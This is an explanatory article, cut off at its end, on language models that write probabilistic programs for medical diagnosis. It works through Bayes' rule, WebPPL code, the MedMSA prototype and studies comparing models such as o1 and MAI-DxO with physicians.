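# Medical reasoning by language models that write probabilistic programs: what inspection can verify and what it cannot

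## Diagnosis as a calculation written in code

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read a patient's case and state what is probably wrong. It can also write a short program that lists the possible diseases, how common each one is and how often each produces the patient's symptoms. A standard algorithm then uses the program to calculate the probability of each disease. Such code is a probabilistic program, which describes how uncertain causes produce observations so that an algorithm can infer the causes from the observations.

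The approach is attractive because a doctor can read the program and object to a line of it. Researchers disagree about how much that is worth. Some would rather judge a medical system by its results, however it reaches them. Others would have experts build one explicit model, check it thoroughly and use it for every patient. Much of the disagreement is about what a reader can establish from the code, and answering that requires knowing how the calculation works.

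### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A patient with a fever and a sore neck may have influenza, meningitis, or something else. The list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings is the differential diagnosis, and ideally each condition on it has a probability. The probabilities matter because doctors sometimes need to act on a less likely condition. For example, a doctor may test for meningitis while believing that influenza is more likely.

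Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 2% of them, 20 people, have a certain disease. That 2% is the prior, the probability of the disease before anyone looks at the patient's findings. One finding, a positive blood test, appears in 80% of the patients with the disease, which makes 16 people, and in 10% of the 980 without it, which makes 98. These two percentages are likelihoods, the probabilities of the finding in patients with and without the disease. Of the 114 patients with the finding, 16 have the disease, so a patient with the finding has about a 14% chance of having the disease. This is the posterior, the probability after taking the finding into account.

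Bayes' rule is the same count written as a formula:

P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) / P(finding) = 0.8 × 0.02 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

The vertical bar means "given". People often confuse the 80% with the 14%. *Conditioning*, a chapter of an online textbook on probabilistic models, discusses a well-known version of the problem in which 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. Many people without statistical training say that a woman with a positive result has a 70% to 90% chance of having cancer, but the correct figure is 7.8%.

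The idea of treating diagnosis as a calculation goes back to *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959), a *Science* article that applied logic and probability to physicians' reasoning. The later commentary *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited* ranks it as the most important article of the period before 1960. Hand-built diagnostic systems followed the 1959 article, long before language models.

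### The same example as a program

Here is the blood test example in WebPPL, a small probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript:

```
var patient = function() {
  var disease = flip(0.02);
  var finding = disease ? flip(0.8) : flip(0.1);
  condition(finding);
  return disease;
};

Infer({model: patient, method: 'rejection', samples: 5000});
```

The first line begins a procedure for generating one imaginary patient. In the second, `flip(0.02)` tosses a weighted coin that comes up "true" 2% of the time, which determines whether the patient has the disease. This 2% is the prior. The third line sets the likelihoods, giving the finding an 80% chance of appearing if the patient has the disease and a 10% chance otherwise. The `condition` line records that the doctor has observed the finding. Without this step, called conditioning, the program would return the 2% it started with. The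 `return` line specifies the quantity of interest, and `Infer` runs the program and collects the answer.

The method in the last line, rejection sampling, is about as simple as an algorithm gets. Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation*, describe it as a loop: simulate a case, check it against the condition, keep it if it passes and otherwise throw it away and start again. In 1,000 simulated patients one would expect roughly this:

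| Simulated patient | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, finding present | 16 | Kept |
| Disease, finding absent | 4 | Discarded |
| No disease, finding present | 98 | Kept |
| No disease, finding absent | 882 | Discarded |

Of the patients who remain, 16 in 114 have the disease. The algorithm never uses Bayes' rule; it gets the same answer by counting.

The simulated patients are random, so the count varies from run to run. When the textbook's mammogram program simulated 1,000 women, 106 tested positive and 7 of those had cancer, which gives 6.6% instead of the exact 7.8%. More samples reduce the error. In the blood test program, the typical error is about half a percentage point with 5,000 kept patients and about three and a half points with 100, which is the default according to WebPPL's *Methods*.

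A worse problem is that the algorithm discards nearly everything it simulates when the patient's combination of findings is rare. *Prologue*, which opens the same textbook's discussion of inference algorithms, has a toy program with three coins and the condition that at least two come up true. If each coin has a 10% chance of coming up true, about one run in 36 meets the condition. At 1%, about one in 3,400 does, and the method becomes impractical. An alternative called enumeration works through every possible combination of coin tosses and adds up their exact probabilities. Rare findings don't slow it down, but each additional coin doubles the number of combinations. The program defines the answer to be computed, and the choice of algorithm affects speed and precision. *Church* (2012), which describes an earlier language of this type, presents this separation as an advantage because people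 can write a model without writing any inference code for it.

For one disease and one finding, the calculation can be done on paper. Code becomes useful when a patient can have several diseases at once. Freer and colleagues give an example with 11 diseases and 7 symptoms. Each disease a patient has can independently cause each symptom with its own probability, and each symptom can also occur without a listed disease causing it. The symptom is present if at least one of these possible causes produces it, an arrangement known as a noisy-OR. In their tables, influenza causes fever 40% of the time and unexplained fever has a probability of 6%, so a patient with influenza alone has a fever with probability 1 − (0.6 × 0.94), or about 44%.

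Given a fever and a sore neck, this program makes influenza alone about seven times as likely as meningitis alone. Among simulated patients with those symptoms, meningitis, and no other disease except possibly influenza, the probability of influenza is 9%, close to its prior of 8%. Meningitis already accounts for the symptoms, so they add little evidence for influenza. Statisticians call this explaining away. It is also clinical common sense, and the program reproduces it although nobody wrote it in as a rule.

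### How a language model writes the program

Until recently, a person had to write all of this by hand. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed having a language model translate ordinary English into probabilistic code and leaving the inference to a separate algorithm. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) turned the proposal into a pipeline that takes a short written scenario and produces a WebPPL program specific to that scenario.

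The language model first translates each observation into a `condition` statement and each question into something for the program to return. In a medical case, "she has a fever" might become `condition(has_fever(patient))`. `has_fever` is a placeholder, since no code yet defines what causes a fever. Next the language model describes in prose the background knowledge it considers relevant and lists which variables depend on which. At these stages it produces several candidates, scores them and passes on the best. Then it writes the program itself, filling in the placeholders and choosing the numbers. The pipeline applies rejection sampling to the first program that runs and yields an answer.

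This is feasible because the program is small. A complete model of medicine would be impractical to write and very slow to run, so the language model includes only the few conditions and findings that seem to matter for this patient. It may select the wrong ones, and a condition left out of the program cannot appear in the answer.

Wong and colleagues tested the pipeline on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, in which people guessed how strong the athletes were and who would win the next match. The programs came closer to people's guesses than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned in writing first. This is decent evidence that a language model can turn a loose description into a sensible program. Because the test measured agreement with people's guesses, it provides no evidence about medical accuracy. The language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion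 parameters, is also old by now. Collins, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures*, have since applied the method to diagnosis in a prototype called MedMSA. Other systems divide the work differently. In *ProbMedTOD* (2026), for example, a language model estimates the probabilities for one diagnostic network covering a whole set of diseases.

A language model can also answer end to end, taking in the case and outputting "about 14%", perhaps with a paragraph of reasoning. The figure may well be right, but no separate calculation connects the reasoning to it. If a doctor replies that the disease is far more common at this clinic, the model will produce a new number, and the doctor has no way to tell whether it moved by the right amount. With the program, the doctor can change the prevalence from 0.02 to 0.10 and run it again. Of 1,000 patients, 100 now have the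 disease, and 80 of them have the finding, as do 90 of the healthy patients, so the answer is 80 in 170, or 47%.

The 0.02 still came from a language model, though. Writing a program moves the model's judgment from the final answer to the assumptions, where people can see it.

### What "verifiable" can mean

Supporters of the approach describe its answers as verifiable. This can mean that the calculation follows from the assumptions, that the assumptions are medically true, or that the answers are correct for real patients. Each standard needs its own evidence, and a program can meet one and fail another.

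Anyone can check whether the calculation follows from the assumptions by rerunning the program or comparing its result with that of a different algorithm. This takes no medical knowledge, but it also can't show whether the assumptions are medically accurate. Freer and colleagues state that they made up every number in their tables, so the sevenfold lead of influenza over meningitis is a correct consequence of invented figures. If the invented prior for meningitis were 3% instead of 0.3%, equally valid arithmetic would make meningitis alone about one and a half times as likely as influenza alone.

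Checking whether the assumptions are true requires evidence from outside the code, such as studies or patient records. An assumption can also be true for one group of patients and false for another. A disease that affects 2% of the patients at a general practice might affect 20% at a specialist clinic, because other doctors refer suspected cases there. A positive result on the same blood test would then mean a 14% chance of disease at the practice and 67% at the clinic. A reader who knows that 2% is a published figure therefore still doesn't know whether it applies to the patient being diagnosed. The structure of a program is also a medical assumption. For example, a program might allow only one disease per patient, and a reader who checked only its numbers would miss this.

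Checking whether the answers are right requires knowing what happened to the patients afterwards. The usual standard for probabilities is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a calibrated system gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, about 60 of them should turn out to have it. One patient's outcome can't show whether a system is calibrated, since someone given a 14% chance may or may not be ill.

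Correct inference gives calibrated answers when the simulated patients match the real ones in the relevant proportions, but it cannot make them match. If the true prior is 10% and the program uses 2%, patients to whom the program assigns a 14% probability will have the disease 47% of the time, and a million more samples won't correct the error. Calibrated answers can also be useless for deciding whom to treat. If the true prior is 2%, a system that ignored the blood test and assigned 2% to all 1,000 patients would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't show which patients were more likely to have the disease.

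A program can give a correct answer from wrong assumptions. Suppose it doubles the true prior, to 4%, and halves the true likelihood, to 40%. Of 1,000 simulated patients, 40 have the disease and 16 of those test positive, along with 96 healthy patients. The posterior is 16 in 112, again 14%. The two errors cancel out, so following up the patients who test positive would never reveal them. The errors do affect patients who test negative, to whom the program gives a 2.7% chance of disease when the true figure is 0.5%. Someone who knew the correct medical figures would have caught both errors by reading the code, before any patient was tested.

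A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the answer. When a language model writes a paragraph justifying its diagnosis, the paragraph may describe how the model reached it, or it may be a plausible story that had little to do with it. In a probabilistic program, the code itself computes the posterior, so deleting the line about the blood test changes the answer. But the code shows only how the assumptions lead to the answer, not why the language model wrote 0.02. If the model adds a comment beside the number, such as "rare in this age group", the algorithm skips it when it runs, and the comment may or may not be the reason for the number.

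## The case for checking the program

Collins and colleagues designed MedMSA for decisions that doctors must make quickly with too little information. For example, a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The cause may be a heart attack, a collapsed lung or heartburn, and the doctor cannot ask every question or run every test. Missing a heart attack would be catastrophic, but a full cardiac work-up for someone with heartburn is slow and invasive, and other patients are waiting. The doctor needs to know roughly how likely each explanation is.

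A language model can supply such figures in seconds, but Collins and colleagues object to relying on them for two reasons. Evaluations suggest that language models handle uncertainty unevenly. Also, the reasoning a model writes out is not always the reasoning that led to its answer, so a doctor who reads it may not be checking how the model reached that answer.

A complete probabilistic model of medicine would solve both problems in principle, but nobody can build one. Its priors would have to cover the whole medical literature and much that doctors know but never publish. Patients also mention things no designer planned for, such as having just shoveled snow, and someone would have to translate each remark into the model's terms. MedMSA avoids the need for a complete model by having a language model write a small program for each patient.

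In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and a senior author of the MedMSA paper, fits this division of labor into a broader view of intelligence. He thinks language models are good models of how people use language but poor models of thinking as a whole. A fairly small language model might be enough if it only had to translate and Bayesian inference did the reasoning.

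Part of his evidence is that language models can do well on hard tasks and poorly on easier ones. OpenAI's o1 scored among the top 0.1% of American high school students on a hard mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe properly. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Both models are out of date, so these examples are weak evidence about current ones. But the case for checking the program doesn't depend on them, because a doctor who receives only a model's conclusion can't check the reasoning behind it, however good that reasoning is.

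### Why the code is worth reading

The inference algorithm computes the posterior from the code alone, so the language model can affect the result only through the program it writes. When the answer is badly wrong, the code must contain something false or leave out something important, so a reader knows to look there for the error.

The code also keeps assumptions separate, with the prior for a heart attack on one line and the chance that a collapsed lung makes a strange noise on another. Suppose a language model, without writing a program, outputs a 12% chance that a patient has a heart attack, and the doctor thinks this is too high. The model may have overestimated how common heart attacks are in patients like this one, or how strongly chest pain points to them, but the doctor can't tell which from the 12% alone. In a program, these are separate numbers, so the doctor can object to one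 and accept the other.

The assumptions in a program are separate, so a doctor can change one and keep the rest fixed. Any difference in the result beyond sampling noise then comes from that edit. A chatbot given one correction may also revise its other judgments without the doctor knowing.

The algorithm is the only part the doctor doesn't have to read, because rejection sampling contains no medical content and works the same way for every patient. Specialists can prove it correct and test it on problems with known answers, and everyone can then rely on it. With a few thousand samples, the remaining error is too small to matter to most clinical decisions.

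All four steps hold up reasonably well, but they establish only that someone can audit the program. They don't establish that a busy doctor will, or that a doctor who reads `flip(0.9)` will know whether 0.9 is right, and they give no reason to expect the language model to choose good numbers. Collins and colleagues describe formal Bayesian predictions as calibrated "by design", which is true only if the program's assumptions match the patients it is used on. In their shorter abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they promise "practically useful and verifiable" predictions and omit the word "calibrated".

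### From a story about Sean to a program

The test cases are four short descriptions of a patient named Sean, who has chest pain and feels lightheaded in all of them. One gives no further information. In another he is over 60 and does not exercise, and in a third he is a teenage athlete. The last describes the same teenage athlete with a clicking or crunching noise coming from his chest, a detail based on a real case in a co-author's family. The noise is meant to raise the possibility of pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, which is rare. For each case, MedMSA has to answer whether Sean is having a heart attack and what ailment he has, without a list of diseases to choose from.

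The language model throughout is LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with no special training for the task. It follows the same stages as the pipeline of Wong and colleagues, starting by translating each sentence into code. For example, "Sean has chest pain" becomes `condition(has_chest_pain('sean'))`.

The prose sketch comes next. One sketch for the clicking case described heart attacks as relatively rare in teenagers, identified the chest noise as a distinctive clue and listed pneumothorax as a possible cause. It also included the assumption that a single ailment explains all the symptoms. A list of variables and dependencies follows the sketch. Wong and colleagues found that the finished code reflected the prose more accurately when the language model had made such a list.

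Then the language model writes the full program in WebPPL. Few people use WebPPL, so the model's training data contains little of it, and the prompt needs worked examples. These cover a tug-of-war, a student exam, purchases in a shop and a medical case. Collins and colleagues also wrote an example about a patient named Marie, who has come back from abroad with dysentery. In her program, the prior probability of a parasite is 0.000001 for someone who has stayed at home and 0.05 for a recent traveler. Examples like this show the language model how to set priors based on a patient's circumstances.

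Each finished program must pass three checks. The language model rates whether the program makes sense, the computer tests whether it is valid code, and a final test checks whether inference can start within 90 seconds. Only the rating concerns medicine, and it comes from the same language model that wrote the program. MedMSA then draws 5,000 samples from each program that passes. The procedure involves chance, so a second run can produce a program with different diseases. MedMSA therefore makes 20 attempts per vignette and pools the samples from all the programs that work, after merging different names for the same disease.

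One of the programs for the clicking case has this line:

```
var pneumothorax_prob = is_athlete(patient) ? 0.01 : 0.001;
```

It gives pneumothorax a weight of 0.01 if the patient is an athlete and 0.001 if not. The comment above it in the code calls the condition somewhat rare but more common in athletes. For a teenage athlete, the program contains the following numbers:

| Condition | Prior weight | Chance of the noise |
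|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.0001 | 10% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.01 | 90% |
| Sports injury | 0.1 | 20% |
| Other | 0.1 | 1% |

A reader can calculate how the noise changes the odds of pneumothorax against "other". Pneumothorax starts out one-tenth as likely as "other". The noise is 90 times as likely with pneumothorax, so after the noise, pneumothorax is nine times as likely as "other". Chest pain and lightheadedness have their own lines in the program, which shift the odds further. If a lung specialist sees no reason to treat athletes differently and replaces 0.01 with 0.001, the noise leaves the two explanations about equally likely. The specialist has then shown that the result depends heavily on this assumption, and measured by how much, without querying the language model.

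This is the most persuasive version of the argument. It also shows how much depends on numbers that a language model made up. Collins and colleagues say it is unclear whether the values in this program match what a doctor would expect.

### What the prototype did

Slightly more than half of the attempts produced a program that ran, 42 out of 80. Pneumothorax turned up only where the noise did:

| What the vignette adds to chest pain and lightheadedness | Programs that ran, out of 20 | Programs that included pneumothorax |
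|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Over 60, does not exercise | 15 | 0 |
| Teenager, athlete | 8 | 0 |
| Teenager, athlete, noise from the chest | 10 | 4 |

This pattern is unlikely to be luck, because if the noise made no difference, all four programs with pneumothorax would fall in the last row only about once in 500 times. The pooled probabilities also moved in the directions Collins and colleagues intended when they wrote the vignettes. A heart attack was more likely for the older Sean who doesn't exercise than for the young athlete, for whom a panic attack was much more likely. So the language model adapts its programs to the patient. But six of the ten programs for the clicking case left out pneumothorax, so those six could not have included it in their answer, however strongly the clicking pointed to it.

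The test did not measure accuracy, because Sean is fictional and has no correct diagnosis to compare the answers with. Collins and colleagues also did not ask LLaMA 3.3 the same questions directly as an end-to-end baseline. It may well have shown the same trends, since any system with a little medical knowledge should rate heart attacks as more likely at 60 than at 16. The same team also wrote the vignettes, set the expectations and built the system. The test is fine as a demonstration that the parts fit together, which is how they present it, but it gives no evidence that writing a program leads to better diagnoses than answering directly.

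The 38 failures aren't very informative. LLaMA 3.3 was already an old model when the paper came out in May 2026, and WebPPL made the task harder. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted the same pipeline to Pyro, a probabilistic language based on Python, partly because modern language models write Python better. A current model would probably fail much less often. Programs that run but give wrong results are more dangerous than programs that don't run, which MedMSA detects and discards. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, found that 15% to 47% of the runnable probabilistic programs that language models wrote from scratch were statistically wrong.

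One physician, a co-author of the paper, reviewed the results and found them generally sensible, especially for the two vignettes about the teenager, but thought the probability of a heart attack was much too high in the other two. In the vignette that gives no further details about Sean, a muscle or bone problem or a respiratory infection might belong at the top of the list. The physician also objected that "Other" received far too much probability and isn't a diagnosis a doctor can act on. Its probability is high partly because each program uses "Other" for whatever it doesn't name, so the pooled "Other" can include conditions that other programs name.

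These criticisms are useful, and a review by one person with a stake in the project is a start. But the physician reviewed only the answers, which is also possible with an end-to-end system. A doctor would have called the same heart attack figure too high if a chatbot had produced it. The program's advantage should appear at the next step, when the physician opens the code, finds the number responsible, corrects it and gets a sensible answer. Collins and colleagues don't report a physician doing this.

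They do show a simpler edit. They take a program for a Sean who is over 60 and does not exercise, change the `condition` line so that he does exercise, and rerun the inference to see how likely a heart attack would then be. A doctor might use this, because patients often correct their story halfway through a visit. Editing the program would be better than writing a new one for the corrected story, since a new program might differ in many other ways.

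Still, this edit changes a fact about Sean rather than the medical assumptions an audit is supposed to check. It also changes only one program. MedMSA's answer for this vignette pools 15 programs with equal weight, so correcting one moves the pooled probability of a heart attack by less than seven percentage points. A doctor who disagreed with an assumption shared by all 15 would have to find and fix it in each program.

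### The sports experiments behind it

The better evidence for the approach comes from sports. Wong and colleagues wanted to explain how people reason about unfamiliar situations in which almost anything might matter. They hypothesized that people build a small mental model for the occasion, much as the pipeline writes a small program, and reason within it instead of consulting everything they know.

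In a test of this, participants read short accounts of invented tournaments. A typical account described who beat whom in a few matches and was followed by eight questions. Three were about how strong particular athletes were, three about how hard they tried (or, in biathlon, how well they shot) in a particular match, and two about who would win a new match. Participants answered each question with five clicks on a scale, which they could place close together if they felt sure or spread out if they didn't.

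In the first experiment, 78 people read a detailed explanation of how strength and effort decide a match. In the second, 80 people got only a brief description and had to fill in the rest from general knowledge. For the third, Wong and colleagues had other participants play sports commentator and add a detail that would change their own prediction, such as an athlete pulling a shoulder muscle or taking an energy drink. Then 20 new people judged nine stories containing these details. This experiment is the closest to medicine because the added details, like the clicking in Sean's chest, are facts that no model built in advance would have a variable for. One generated program handled the energy drink by multiplying the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.

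Across the three experiments, the generated programs matched people's judgments better overall than the same language model did without them. The programs generally matched people's answers about as closely as two random halves of the participants matched each other, which is about the best match that could be expected. The advantage over the language model alone was largest in the third experiment. There was hardly any advantage for biathlon, and the reason is uncertain, though participants said they didn't know the sport.

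Wong and colleagues suggest that the programs helped because the language model, working alone, seemed to give too much weight to surprising results. When a strong athlete lost once to a weak one, the model sometimes rated the weak athlete as the stronger, despite several results pointing the other way. A program that includes effort allows for another explanation, that the strong athlete had an off day, and the inference algorithm weighs this against the rest of the record. If they are right, this matters for diagnosis, where one odd test result often conflicts with everything else. But their suggestion rests on what they call a tentative look at the answers. They expected leading reasoning models to do better on their own and also to write better programs, and they didn't test which effect would be larger.

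Reading the code also turned up mistakes. For instance, a team's average speed might decide the race in the prose sketch while the code computed something else. More seriously, the programs often mishandled injuries that affect only later matches, until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for reasoning about time. The good result in the third experiment is therefore partly due to human help.

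The larger limitation is that people can be wrong, and a system that matches their judgments will repeat their errors. A system that answered the mammogram problem as many people do would overstate the chance of cancer about tenfold. A hospital would have to reject it, even though matching people's answers is a success for a theory of how people think. Wong and colleagues are clear about this difference and leave the accuracy of the generated programs for future work.

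The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, a separate group at Princeton, complicates the case for checking the program. They had a language model write probabilistic programs for thousands of invented scenarios, about 5,000 of them in healthcare, and trained small language models to reproduce the programs' answers directly. On the sports stories, they compared the results with people's judgments using R², where 1 is perfect agreement. Wong and colleagues' programs scored 0.769. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than the one Wong and colleagues used, scored 0.509 before training and 0.775 after.

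Zhang and colleagues also report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, did worse than the untrained Llama on their own scenarios. But the answer key for those scenarios was the output of the generated programs, so a large gap between Gemini's answers and the key could mean that either Gemini or the programs were wrong. The healthcare scenarios have the same problem, so they can't show whether any model's medical probabilities are correct.

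The 0.775 is harder to dismiss because the trained model writes no program when it answers, yet it agrees with people as well as the programs do. If that carried over to medicine, a hospital could get whatever accuracy the programs provide without running one. The reason to keep the program would then be that a doctor can read and correct it, but neither MedMSA nor the sports experiments tested that part of the argument.

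## The case for judging a clinical model by its results

If a model can give equally good answers without writing a program, a hospital could ignore how it reaches them and check how often they are right. Doctors already judge some drugs by evidence of what happens to the patients who take them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain.

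In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used examples like these to defend AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. He argued that opaque decisions are more common in medicine than critics of AI realize, and that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and confirming that it is accurate.

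A convincing explanation can also be wrong. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. Any cardiologist could have followed the reasoning and approved it. Then a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. A doctor who audits a generated program relies on the same kind of medical theory, so the doctor would miss an error that the whole profession shares.

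Testing by results also works when nobody knows where to look for the error. A missing disease, a bad prior and a bug in the code all lead to wrong answers. Even the two errors that cancel out in the blood test program would show up if someone also followed the patients who test negative.

### Rudin's reply

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a conclusion close to London's in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They examined methods that explain a model's output after the fact, such as heat maps of the parts of an X-ray that influenced the output. A heat map can highlight the right area of a lung without showing whether the model responded to a tumor there or to a flaw in the image. They argued that current methods are unlikely to help a doctor decide about an individual patient, and that thorough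 testing, including on data from other sites, is a more direct way to achieve safety.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also distrusts these explanations but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that developers should instead build models people can understand. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that even one false negative may be unacceptable when the stakes are high, and questions whether such decisions ever require a black box.

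There is little reason to accept a black box if an understandable model is as accurate. Equal accuracy is plausible for a risk score calculated from a dozen measurements, but harder to achieve for diagnosis from a written case. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* since the 1950s. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models have consistently beaten older systems on these cases. Those older systems included Bayesian and rule-based ones that people could inspect. Patients are worse off with a readable model if it misses diagnoses that a black box would have found.

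A generated program partly meets Rudin's demand. The code computes the answer, so the answer needs no separate explanation afterwards, but the diseases and numbers in the code come from a language model, which is a black box.

### How a language model compared with physicians

Brodeur and colleagues compared language models with physicians in six experiments. Most used o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78% of 143 cases from the journal, and its first choice was correct in 52%. The model did about as well on cases published after its training data ended, so memorized answers probably don't explain the result.

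In the last experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 real patients who had been admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three stages of each visit, the full o1 model and two experienced internal medicine physicians received the same text from the patient's record and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians read the whole record, including follow-up visits, to determine the correct diagnosis. They scored the lists without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. When asked to guess, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell.

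| Stage of the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1's list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. Its lead was largest when the least information was available, which is the situation Collins and colleagues had in mind for MedMSA. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients.

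This is much stronger evidence than MedMSA's four vignettes. Still, it comes from one hospital and two physicians, and the scorers gave a list the same score only 54% of the time before they settled their differences. The physicians also worked from text, without seeing or hearing the patient. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. But he objected to a press release claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, since the task was to give a second opinion, not to manage patients in real time. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and where to send them, and may not need an exact diagnosis for that.

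Accuracy also counts every error equally, so missing a pulled muscle lowers the score as much as missing a heart attack. On a set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues separately counted how many of the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss appeared in each list of possible diagnoses. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for physicians. This measure may matter more than accuracy in emergency medicine.

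### Microsoft's simulated consultations

The journal's cases normally give the reader all the findings at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 of the cases into simulated consultations to test those decisions. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient and can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file reveals findings only on request. If the file doesn't contain a test result, it generates a plausible one. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

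Their own system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and another chooses tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The first doctor's instructions are to update the probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", but the language model writes the new numbers itself, without using an inference algorithm.

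| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3, without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. The best physician got 41% right. But Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines, language models or any other online source, because the cases and their solutions are on the internet. A generalist facing a case this unusual would normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist, so the study's rules account for part of the fourfold lead reported in the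 preprint.

The version that *Science* published on October 22, 2026 has a fairer comparison. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives accuracies of about 83% for the system and 36% for the physicians. So access to references helps doctors considerably but still leaves them far behind the system. The system scored 80% on a second set of cases, from emergency departments, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

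Most of this accuracy seems to come from the underlying language model. The physician Yusuf Yeşil argues this in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026), and the preprint supports it. Adding the panel without a budget raised o3's accuracy by only about three points, which was not statistically significant, but the saving on tests was significant. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 pursued a diagnosis of antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

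The simulation seems careful. Physicians reviewed 508 of the replies from the model holding the case file, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis. The choice of patients is a bigger problem. Every patient had an illness unusual or instructive enough for a medical journal. Because none was healthy, Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives.

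That matters a great deal for rare diseases. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients have one, and a system finds 8 of them but also diagnoses it in 1% of the healthy patients. It would raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one in 13 of its positive diagnoses would be correct. A benchmark without healthy patients can measure how many of the sick patients the system finds, but not how often it diagnoses the disease in healthy ones.

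### Testing the doctor and the model together

Drug trials measure what happens to patients, so if AI is to be judged as drugs are, its trials should measure that too. Neither Brodeur and colleagues nor Nori and colleagues measured whether patients recovered sooner or avoided harm. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of their care. Microsoft and Beth Israel plan to test MAI-DxO on triage in emergency waiting rooms, and Yesil also mentions a trial at the Mayo Clinic.

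Such trials need to test doctors using the model, since few hospitals would let it work alone. Earlier experiments with GPT-4 suggest that a model can score much higher alone than doctors who have access to it. On six diagnostic cases, Brodeur and colleagues report median scores of 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians who could use it and 74% for physicians who could not.

The results were somewhat better for decisions about treatment and further tests. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial that randomly assigned 92 physicians to answer five written cases with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 41% with it and 34% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. GPT-4 is very old by now, and o1-preview later scored 89% on the same five cases. But a better model doesn't guarantee that doctors will know when to follow it. Supporters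 of readable programs could reasonably say they want to solve this problem, because a doctor who sees why a model disagrees may be more willing to change their mind, but they would need a trial of their own to show it.

### Are the probabilities any good?

A system can name the right disease and still be badly wrong about how likely it is, and most of the scores above don't measure this.

One experiment by Brodeur and colleagues did. They asked o1-preview for the probability of a disease before and after a test, 100 times for each question. They compared its answers with those of GPT-4 and 553 clinicians, and with reference ranges that experts had drawn from the medical literature. The 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gives these median answers for a patient who has just tested positive:

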